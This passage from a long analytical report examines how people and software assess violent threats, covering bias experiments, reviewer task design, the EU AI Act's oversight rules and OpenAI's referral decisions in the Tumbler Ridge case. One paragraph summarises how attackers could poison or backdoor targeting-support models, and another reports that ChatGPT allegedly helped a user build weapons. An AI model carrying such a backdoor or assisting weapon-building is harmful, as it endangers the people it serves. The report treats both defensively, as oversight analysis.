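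It is less certain that Channel would have prevented the murders, because participation is voluntary and the attack came more than four years after the first referral. Prevent received about 6,300 referrals in the year to March 2020, and very few of those people went on to kill anyone. It therefore makes sense not to treat every violent teenager as a future terrorist, but that is a poor reason to close a case while the most useful evidence is still expected.

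The government has since changed how officers assess such cases. A single assessment framework, introduced in September 2024, now follows each case from Prevent into Channel, according to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026). Closing a repeat referral will also need senior sign-off, according to *Southport Inquiry*, Home Secretary Mahmood's statement to Parliament. Sign-off will help only if the senior officer looks for something new. In the 2019 case, a supervisor agreed with the officer's assessment, and the supervisor's later review entry was a copy of the same comments. The inquiry's second phase, which began in July 2026, is examining whether current arrangements can identify and manage people fixated on violence, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 2 Begins* (2026).

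### How race changes threat judgements

Assessors can also be biased by who a person is. This bias is hard to measure in real cases because people from different groups may also differ in what they have done. Experiments avoid this problem by keeping the behaviour the same and changing only the person's group.

The best-known experiments use a simple video game. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues showed participants pictures of 20 young men, 10 black and 10 white, each holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or wallet. Participants pressed one button to shoot armed men and another to spare unarmed ones. With 0.85 seconds to respond, they were faster to shoot armed men who were black than armed men who were white, and faster to spare unarmed men who were white than unarmed men who were black. When the researchers cut the time to 0.63 seconds,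 the same bias appeared in their errors. Black and white participants were equally biased, and the size of the bias did not depend on how prejudiced people said they were. An agency therefore can't count on removing such a bias by appointing a racially mixed panel or rejecting openly prejudiced applicants.

*Is the evidence from racial bias shooting task studies a smoking gun?* (Mekawi and Bresin, 2015) combined 42 studies of this kind and found a small average effect. Participants were quicker to shoot armed black men by 0.13 standard deviations, and their threshold for shooting was 0.19 standard deviations lower for black men. Training may also help, because Correll's team later found that police officers showed as much bias in their speed as members of the public but did not set a lower threshold for shooting black men.

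*The Reverse Racism Effect* (James, James and Vila, 2016) found the opposite result in an experiment that put 80 police officers in front of realistic, life-size video scenarios. The officers were slower to shoot armed black suspects than armed white ones and less likely to shoot unarmed black suspects, even though a separate test showed that they associated black people with weapons. They may have been worried about the consequences of shooting a black man. Button presses in a laboratory may not predict what trained people do in the field, and an assessor who is trying not to be biased can overcorrect.

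Most threat assessors read files and have much longer than a second, so *Two Strikes* (2015), by Okonofua and Eberhardt, is closer to their work. Teachers read about a boy who had misbehaved twice in minor ways. For some he had a typically black name, such as Darnell, and for others he was called Jake or Greg. The name made little difference to how the teachers reacted to the first incident. After the second, they were more troubled by the black pupil and wanted to punish him more severely. A second experiment found that teachers were more likely to see the black pupil's behaviour as part of a pattern. Assessors look for patterns too, and are expected to under policies on repeat referrals. An agency that treats a second referral more seriously should check whether its staff do so equally for everyone.

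Small biases compound when a case passes through several people. Suppose a teacher, a police officer and a panel are each 10% more likely to refer a harmless black pupil than a harmless white pupil with the same record. The black pupil is then 33% more likely to be referred at all three stages, since 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 is about 1.33.

### Biased records, tampered systems and suppliers' interests

Software can learn from records shaped by prejudice, even though it has none of its own. Imagine two districts with 10,000 residents each, 5% of whom carry a knife. The police stop 2,000 people in the first district and find 100 knives, and they stop 500 in the second and find 25. A program that learns from the number of finds will rate the first district four times as dangerous. If commanders then assign patrols in proportion to its ratings, the police will keep finding four times as many knives there,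 and the program will seem to be right. Removing race from the data doesn't help if the two districts have different racial make-ups.

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published algorithm for predicting crime locations to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed police to black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug offences are an extreme example because few victims report them, so the records mostly show where officers looked. The problem is smaller for murder, which usually comes to light whether or not police are patrolling nearby.

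In the invented districts, the police could discover the mistake by dividing finds by stops, which gives 5% in both. Real comparisons are harder because officers do not stop people at random. Agencies can use outcomes that don't depend on police attention, such as hospital treatment for stab wounds, or examine a small random sample of the people the software would pass over.

An enemy may also deliberately interfere with a system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe three broad ways to do this to software that helps armed forces choose targets. An attacker could corrupt the data a model learns from, feed the model misleading information while it is in use, or alter it so that it passes its tests but misbehaves under particular conditions. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments, but this does not show that anyone has caused them in a military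 system in use. A model altered in the third way would resemble the bribed border officer, because it would do well on every case except those that mattered to the attacker.

Accuracy tests alone are therefore not enough for either. An agency should also restrict who can change the training data and the model, record every change, and be able to restore earlier versions. As with Hanssen's searches, someone other than the people who make the changes should review that record.

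A supplier's interests can conflict with the agency's even when no enemy is involved. If it charges per case processed, it gains from a low threshold. If it is bidding for a renewal, it may advertise the share of threats its product caught and omit the false alarms. A company that assesses its own users has a different conflict, since reporting one of them to the police may bring bad publicity. The agency can limit these conflicts by setting the threshold itself, keeping its own test cases and forbidding unannounced changes to the model. It should also distinguish a supplier's stated limits from hidden ones, because commanders could plan around Anthropic's open restrictions on Claude but not around a secret alteration.

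### When a second assessor helps

Suppose that each of two assessors misses 10% of real threats, and that a case is dropped only if both clear it. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. In practice their misses are usually correlated. Let p be the probability that each misses a threat, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same threats. Then:

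Probability that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both assessors miss a threat is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. The second assessor still catches 45% of the threats the first one misses, but more than five times as many threats get past both as would if their errors were independent.

Two assessors' errors can have a correlation of about 0.5 even if the assessors never speak to each other. Suppose one threat in ten is hard to recognise, and each assessor misses 73% of the hard ones and 3% of the rest. Each misses 10% of all threats, and both miss the same 5.4%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, cites a real example of correlated errors. Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they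 would have if their failures were unrelated, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on difficult problems.

Adding a second assessor also changes the number of false alarms, and the rule for settling disagreements matters as much as the correlation. The table assumes that each assessor wrongly flags 5% of harmless people.

| | Threats missed, ρ = 0 | Harmless people flagged, ρ = 0 | Threats missed, ρ = 0.5 | Harmless people flagged, ρ = 0.5 |
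|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One assessor | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Two, and either can flag | 1% | 9.8% | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Two, and both must agree to flag | 19% | 0.3% | 14.5% | 2.6% |

An agency could let either assessor keep a case open, which burdens the person assessed fairly little, but require both to agree before detaining anyone. If they disagreed, the agency would investigate further instead of closing the case or arresting the person.

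This arrangement protects even more against corruption than against honest error. If the bribed officer works alone, the smuggler she is protecting always gets through. If an honest colleague can also flag him, he gets through only the 10% of the time that the colleague misses him. If both must agree to flag him, he always gets through, because she can refuse. Even when either officer can flag him, she can still get him through if she controls which colleague sees the case or what is in the file. The agency should therefore assign the second assessor at random and give that person access to the original evidence.

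### People and software as checks on each other

A person and a program seem likely to fail on different cases, because a program does not get tired or take bribes, while a person can notice that a pupil is frightened or that a record belongs to someone else. But both can learn the same mistake. If the Home Office had trained a program on Prevent's past decisions, the program might well have learned to close cases that lacked a clear ideology, and it would then have agreed with the officers about the Southport attacker. A program trained on arrests is also a poor check on the officers who made them.

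A person who reads the program's verdict first is also no longer an independent check, as Ghanem points out. In the face-matching experiment, for example, participants adopted some of the system's mistakes. A person and a program are less likely to miss the same threats if each has information that the other lacks.

Replacing the person with a second program may not help much. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that language models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Buying the second model from a different company doesn't fully solve this, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Pairing a language model with a simple handwritten rule can work better than pairing it with another language model, at least for the kinds of case the rule covers.

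People and software can guard against each other being compromised only if nobody controls both. Software could have flagged Hanssen's searches for his own name, and charm or intimidation would not have stopped it. But early in his career he was responsible for the New York office's counterintelligence database. If the FBI had also given a man like him control of the alerts, he could have switched them off. Likewise, a reviewer who has only the supplier's summary of a case may be unable to tell that someone has altered the model.

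An agency can estimate how independent a person and a program are by giving both the same cases with known answers and counting how often both fail. Ghanem suggests dividing that rate by the rate expected if their misses were unrelated. A result of 1 would mean that they were unrelated. In the example above, the result is 5.5% divided by 1%, or 5.5. The estimate needs many real threats, or realistic imitations, because joint failures are rare. It also measures only ordinary mistakes, since the test cases are very unlikely to include the one smuggler the bribed officer has agreed to let through.

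## Designing the reviewer's task

A reviewer can catch a program's mistakes only if her job lets her make her own judgement. The agency decides what she sees and when, how long she has, what she may change, and what happens to her if she disagrees with the program. Researchers have run many experiments on what reviewers see and in what order, mostly with doctors or members of the public. They have tested the other choices much less, so advice on those rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

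### What the reviewer sees besides the score

A reviewer who sees only a score, such as "high risk, 82 out of 100", can accept or distrust it but can't find a mistake in it. The usual remedy is to add an explanation, such as a list of the facts that raised the score most.

Explanations can make over-reliance worse. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes earlier work in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of a system's competence and relied on it more. Steyvers and colleagues, cited in *Who Does What?*, found that explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. A system's fluent paragraph about a man's "escalating fixation" could similarly sway a detective. Reading it closely might not help, since GPT-5's explanations in the parole study did not reliably account for its predictions.

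*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives a more hopeful account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. On this view, an explanation helps if it makes checking easy. The words "violent history" don't save a reviewer any work, but a link to the arrest record may let her see in ten seconds that the record belongs to another man with the same name.

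Whether the software recommends an action can also affect the reviewer's decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between sending police and sending medical help to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only attached a descriptive flag to the case, its bias did not carry over to their decisions. However, such flags may also do less to correct a reviewer's own bad decisions.

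*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) goes further and proposes building the software around the reviewer's own hypotheses. For the school message, the deputy head might name three (a planned attack, a suicidal pupil, a joke), and the program would gather evidence for and against each. This would take longer than reading a score and would not help with a possibility nobody had thought of.

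### Whether the reviewer decides first

People drift towards an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring, and experience only partly protects against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

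One precaution is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. Buçinca's team tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

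| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. They helped people catch more of the AI's errors, but people still did much worse on the meals it got wrong than they would have with no AI. Forcing did not raise overall accuracy. The figures imply that people in the forcing groups were correct on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, against 72% for those who saw its suggestion at once. The extra scepticism probably led them to reject some good advice, and Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduces reliance on correct predictions. An agency therefore has most reason to use forcing where following a wrong score does much more harm than rejecting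 a right one.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, but there is less evidence that they disliked them. On a five-point scale, their wish to use the system frequently was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be chance. The drop was clear only among people who enjoy hard thinking, who also gained the most from forcing. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate more friction. Some will still try to avoid it. An officer who must enter a rating before seeing the score can type "medium" every time, so supervisors should check for reviewers whose first ratings never vary.

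Later results conflict. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less swayed by misleading advice when they decided first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to counteract a biased AI. Participants in that experiment responded to mental health emergencies, a task much closer to threat assessment than choosing ingredients. Answering first did not fully protect people in the face-matching experiment either.

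In threat assessment, reviewers who see only flagged cases know before opening a file that the software rated it suspicious. The agency can weaken this hint by mixing in cases the software did not flag, although reading them takes time.

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's result produces a useful record, even if it does not improve their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises hospitals to store the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and then to count changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The record should also include the action the reviewer proposes, because a police form that recorded only the risk level would miss cases where the reviewer rated the risk correctly but changed the action to fit the AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*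 tested trainee radiologists with misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed what they would do for the patient to fit the AI's mistake.

### Time for each case

Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, told the Financial Times that one reason human oversight fails is that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each case can handle 21 in a seven-hour day. If she has only 20 seconds per case, she can do little more than compare the score with her first impression.

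Spending five extra minutes on each of the 10,090 flags in the earlier example would take about 840 hours, or nearly half a year's work for one person. A minimum review time also doesn't guarantee thought, since a reviewer can open a file and do something else until the time is up. But the 30-second wait in the meal experiment worked about as well as having people decide first, so a short delay may be worth trying where a full first judgement is impractical.

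In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that time per case is only part of the problem. They describe users of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) who get so many requests for approval that they stop reading them. They also argue that long reliance on automation weakens the skills a reviewer needs. Their remedies include rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. A police unit could, for example, have staff assess one case in ten without software.

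Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving demanding designs for the few cases where they are likely to change the decision. A unit could require the full procedure when a flag may lead to an arrest or a search, and a quicker one when the flag leads only to reading another file.

### Power to raise and to lower the risk level

A reviewer who can raise a risk level but not lower it can do almost nothing about false alarms. In the earlier example, the software flagged 10,000 harmless people, and a careful reviewer cut that to 500. If she could only raise ratings, all 10,000 would stay flagged whatever she learned about them. Some agencies may still be tempted to adopt this rule, because a lowered rating looks terrible after an attack. A reviewer who can only lower ratings cannot flag a dangerous person the software missed, even if a worried relative has just phoned her about him.

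Letting a single reviewer both raise and lower ratings has its own risks. The careful reviewer also discarded 18 real threats, and a bribed one could discard the file of anyone she was paid to protect. One answer is to let any reviewer raise a rating but require a second to agree before it is lowered. If the second reviewer is equally skilled and their mistakes are unrelated, the number of real threats discarded falls from 18 to about 4. However, the number of harmless people still flagged rises from 500 to 975, and someone has to read more than 9,500 files a second time. The gain would be smaller if the two reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. This is a good rule for cases that could end in a death, but it takes too much extra work for routine screening.

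### Written reasons

If reviewers must give a written reason for overriding the system, a supervisor, a court or the person assessed can see why they did it. The requirement also discourages overrides based on a vague feeling. But a tired reviewer will agree with the system if agreeing takes one click and overriding it takes ten minutes of typing.

Requiring people to write does not reliably make them think better. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered them towards bad choices, such as an expensive hotel with poor ratings. Without a warning, they followed its recommendations 72% of the time. A dismissible warning shown at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63%, not significantly different from the figure without a warning. The groups were small, and the difference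 between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance. Booking a hotel is also very unlike assessing a suspect, but the result is a reason to keep compulsory writing short.

The agency should ask for a reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the system, so that neither takes more effort. The reason should be a fact about the case rather than a feeling. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's assessments. Sometimes the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than themselves. In a police file, "the system found a second threatening email, which I have now read" would be a useful reason, but "It agreed with the system"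 would add nothing.

### Feedback on outcomes

Reviewers cannot learn which of their judgements were wrong unless somebody tells them, and people in the repeat of the COMPAS experiment did worse without such feedback. But the feedback reviewers get by default is misleading. If a man attacks someone after a reviewer has cleared him, she will hear within hours, whereas she may never hear that a man she kept on a watch list was harmless. She will therefore learn to clear fewer people. To correct this, the agency can tell her how many of the flags she upheld were groundless, and add test cases with known answers. Somebody must then follow cases for months, which costs money and means watching harmless people for longer.

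Feedback can also go from the reviewer to the software. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests questions for checking compliance with the AI Act, including whether reviewers' disagreements with the software feed into its updates. They should, if someone has confirmed who was right. If the supplier just trains the software on reviewers' decisions, it will copy their mistakes, and disagreements will become rarer without any gain in accuracy.

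### Protection from blame for disagreeing

A reviewer who accepts a wrong score shares the blame with the system's supplier and buyer, but one who overrides a correct score takes the blame alone. Suppose a program rates a man high risk, but the reviewer has good reason to think there is only a 2% chance that he will hurt anyone. If she lowers the rating and he attacks someone, the inquiry will focus on her. If she leaves it unchanged and the police search his home when he is harmless, nobody is likely to ask who approved the rating.

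Rewards seem to change how people treat a system's advice. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from an AI model, summarises an experiment in which financial incentives raised the share of faulty AI answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even with both incentives and feedback, people were 44 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. This is a second-hand account, but if incentives do have this effect, fear of being blamed for disagreeing probably makes people override the system less often.

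The agency can promise to judge each decision on what was in the file at the time, and it can examine cases where the reviewer agreed with the score as often as cases where she overrode it. However, a general promise of immunity would also protect careless or corrupt reviewers. The promise should therefore protect reviewers whose decisions turn out badly, but not those who skipped a step, such as opening the record the score depended on. Some victims' families will still find it hard to accept that an official made a fatal mistake and kept her job.

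### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these choices into legal duties for high-risk systems, including many police tools. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, which *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
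- disregard or override the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign human oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. This matters as much as Article 14, because a supplier can build an override button but cannot give a constable the time or confidence to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly calls oversight an organisational problem first and a screen design problem second.

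Article 14 requires that a reviewer be able to override the system's outputs, but not that a person examine every one. A rule that let reviewers raise ratings but never lower them would therefore probably fall short. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

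The duty about automation bias is the weakest of the five, because people can be aware of a problem and still give in to it. Training on the subject might therefore satisfy an inspector without changing any decisions. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study, found that clinicians trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites Wang and colleagues, who studied 40 clinicians and attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help to automation bias.

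These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including those for law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a police force that wants these protections has to write them into its contract with the supplier.

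### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they can do more harm than good. Green argues that people mostly can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, although the policies rely on them to do so. He cites evidence that people defer to bad advice and that judges and police officers often override algorithms for poor reasons. The policies then fail to prevent harm but make the system look safe, so an agency can adopt a faulty tool without having to defend it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the front-line official who was supposed to catch the error.

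He would move the burden from the reviewer to the institution, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires effective oversight, whereas the GDPR's rule against "solely" automated decisions seems to require only that a person take part. A supervisor who watches a system closely and can stop it may protect people better than an official who signs every case. This is a fair reply to the claim that oversight rules require only a human presence. But oversight can still be ineffective when the law requires otherwise, and Green's worry still applies if inspectors accept a job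 description as proof of effectiveness.

Others argue that people can oversee automated systems effectively under the right conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the view that an overseer is effective if and only if she has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the system and the case, control over her own attention and conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. An agency can influence all four. Reviewers at the German passenger-data unit reject more than half of the software's matches, so they do not simply approve everything, though their task is fairly easy.

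Green is therefore too pessimistic if he means that people cannot oversee these systems, but he is right that an agency should not assume they will. His point about legitimacy holds even if some reviewers do well, because a rule requiring human oversight reassures the public whether or not the oversight works, unless someone measures the results. The point has also become more pressing. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

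The public approval he proposes takes time, and police cannot publish every detail of a system without helping people evade it. The test is also one-sided if it applies only to algorithms, because a long delay keeps officers' unaided judgement in place even if it is worse. A fair test would require the same evidence about the method already in use.

### A completed review form

The form below is from a fictional police unit. A bus company has forwarded the unit emails from a driver it dismissed. The software shows its output only after the reviewer has saved her own judgement.

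| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Part 1: before the software's output** | |
| Case | Driver, 46, dismissed in January. Eleven emails in six days to his former depot manager. |
| Material read | All eleven emails and the manager's statement. I also rang the manager. |
| First estimate | Medium. He might confront the manager at the depot within two weeks. "You have until the 14th to put this right" could be a threat or a legal deadline. |
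| Proposed action | Visit him within two days. Tell the manager whom to call. |
| Saved | 3 March, 10:22, after 19 minutes |
| **Part 2: the software's output** | |
| Rating | High |
| Facts behind it | Deadline in a message; frequency of emails; arrest for assault in 2019 (record linked) |
| Known weakness | Matches arrest records by name when the date of birth is missing |
| Checks made | Opened the arrest record: it gives a different address and describes a man of about 25. The company's solicitor says the 14th is the last day for the driver's employment tribunal claim. |
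| **Part 3: decision** | |
| Final estimate | Medium, lowered from the software's high |
| Main evidence (required whether or not you agree) | The arrest is not his and the deadline is a legal one. I have not gone down to low because he asked a colleague which shifts the manager works. |
| Final action | Visit tomorrow morning and ask about the shifts. |
| Second reviewer (required to lower a rating) | Read the emails before seeing either rating. Also chose medium. Agrees. |
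| First reviewer's total time | 41 minutes |
| Feedback | Wrong arrest record reported to the supplier today. Both reviewers to hear the outcome of the visit, and again on 3 June. |
| Supervisor | Any later inquiry will judge this decision on the file as it stood at 11:20 on 3 March. |

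## Setting the threshold for action and passing a case on

The fictional police unit could send an officer to the driver's door the next morning. A technology company that finds a worrying conversation can close the account, but it can't visit the user, search a house or arrange treatment, so it has to decide when to tell someone who can. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced that decision in June 2025 over a user who killed eight people the following February. A letter from the company, leaks from its staff and 38 lawsuits have made much of what happened public.

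### The two accounts

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Staff then reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its vice president of global policy wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 (O'Leary, 2026).

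She kept using ChatGPT through a second account. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on part of her chat history, she repeatedly discussed building and using guns between June 2025 and February 2026, and the chatbot often helped. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI says it found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

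### A test designed for emergencies

OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to a spokesperson quoted by The Decoder. A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and might be able to carry it out, and imminent if they may do so soon. A case had to meet both conditions. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI was probably right in June that it was not imminent.

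Imminence is the wrong condition for most threat assessment. Threat assessors try to help people early, and a company that waits for signs of an imminent attack will report few cases early enough for anyone to do that. Requiring imminence makes sense for an emergency call that sends armed officers to a house immediately, but less sense for a report that a specialist police unit will read on the next working day. OpenAI seems to have had only one threshold for any report to the police.

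Evidence of timing is also hard to find in a chat. Someone planning an attack doesn't need to tell a chatbot the date. Unlike the deputy head in the school case, the company's reviewers can't ring the person's teachers to find out more.

She may have named a specific target, though not the place she attacked. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* describes an earlier Mother Jones article, which said that OpenAI had banned her first account because she discussed attacking a famous, real shopping mall. The article did not describe its sources.

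### What the lawsuits claim and OpenAI denies

The Wall Street Journal reported 11 days after the attack that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed in June whether to alert the police, and that some had urged it. Summaries of that report differ on who made the decision. The Decoder attributes it to management, and Fortune (2026) to the group of employees.

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April 2026. On 2 September, people who had been at the school during the attack filed 30 more (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in*, NPR, a US broadcaster). The new lawsuits also make claims about who overruled the reviewers. British Columbia sued on 21 September. The table compares the main allegations with what OpenAI has said. The RCMP is Canada's federal police force and also polices Tumbler Ridge.

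| Question | What the lawsuits allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Did reviewers see a threat? | Trained investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. | A person reviewed the account, and it did not meet the threshold. |
| Who decided? | The global affairs team under Chris Lehane overruled the investigators, and chief executive Sam Altman approved. | Lehane had no part in the original decision, and the investigators do not report to him. |
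| Why? | Executives wanted to protect the company's image. | Politics and public relations played no part. |
| Was the ban effective? | OpenAI's own instructions told banned users how to open a new account. | It had a system for detecting banned users who return, but found the second account only after the attack. |

The denials about Lehane and about motive come from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who told NPR that the investigators and the legal department report to him. Claims Journal (2026) also quotes him as calling it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety. His denials do not establish who made the decision or rule out that the investigators recommended a referral. It matters which account is right because, if people responsible for publicity took part, they had an obvious conflict of interest.

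The claim about the ban comes from the lawsuits that Futurism quotes, which argue that "there were no safeguards to evade". O'Leary's letter concedes only that the detection system missed her.

Some of the evidence should soon be public. On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused OpenAI's request to keep the chats secret, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons, and her order does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. Outsiders will be able to judge from the chats whether the threat looked credible in June, but the chats won't show what staff and executives told each other about it.

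### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says in O'Leary's letter that it changed its criteria "several months ago". Reviewers can now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds in its software. O'Leary writes that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

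Anyone who knows how the case ended would refer it, so an assurance that it would be referred is weak evidence. A better test would be to remove the names from the account of that case and from accounts of 50 others in which no harm followed, give them all to reviewers who don't know the outcomes, and see which ones they refer.

If the new criteria were in force before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned, and a reviewer might have reopened the shooter's account before the attack. Global News asked the company when the changes took effect and did not get an answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). Any organisation that lowers its threshold should review the cases it closed under the old one, starting with those that came closest to meeting it.

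The standard has changed less than the letter suggests. In 2025, OpenAI said that it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. *Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, says that the company notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company now commits to notifying the police, but still only if the risk is imminent. Reviewers may have to decide whether it is without knowing when the person plans to act, and two of them could easily disagree about the same chat.

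### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

OpenAI now refers many more people. Before the attack, it typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a later Wall Street Journal report. On 30 October 2026, the company announced it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before.

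Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say how many of the referrals led to an arrest or a charge, which countries received them, or how many conversations they came from. The company says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, which may be true, but the total could also include 190 harmless people visited by police and only 10 dangerous ones. Part of the rise in referrals may also come from better detection rather than a lower threshold.

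Two cases show what a referral can lead to. In Florida, OpenAI's software flagged a 25-year-old man's threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend, an employee reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, which told local investigators. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian news report based on the German newspaper Bild, says a court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting the woman or owning a gun. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers, after OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo reports that the farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

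The lawyer's complaint matters whether or not the farmer is guilty. The meaning of a violent sentence depends on whether the chatbot had just proposed a crime story or had spent an hour encouraging the user, and investigators can't tell which from half a conversation.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The company has not committed to publishing particular figures. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found a real danger, but the company can calculate that only if police tell it what they found.

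### Which step failed

Detection worked on the first account but failed on the second. This second failure was probably the more serious one. By autumn 2025 she was discussing guns she was working on, so a reviewer who had seen those chats alongside the banned account would have had much stronger evidence, much closer to the attack.

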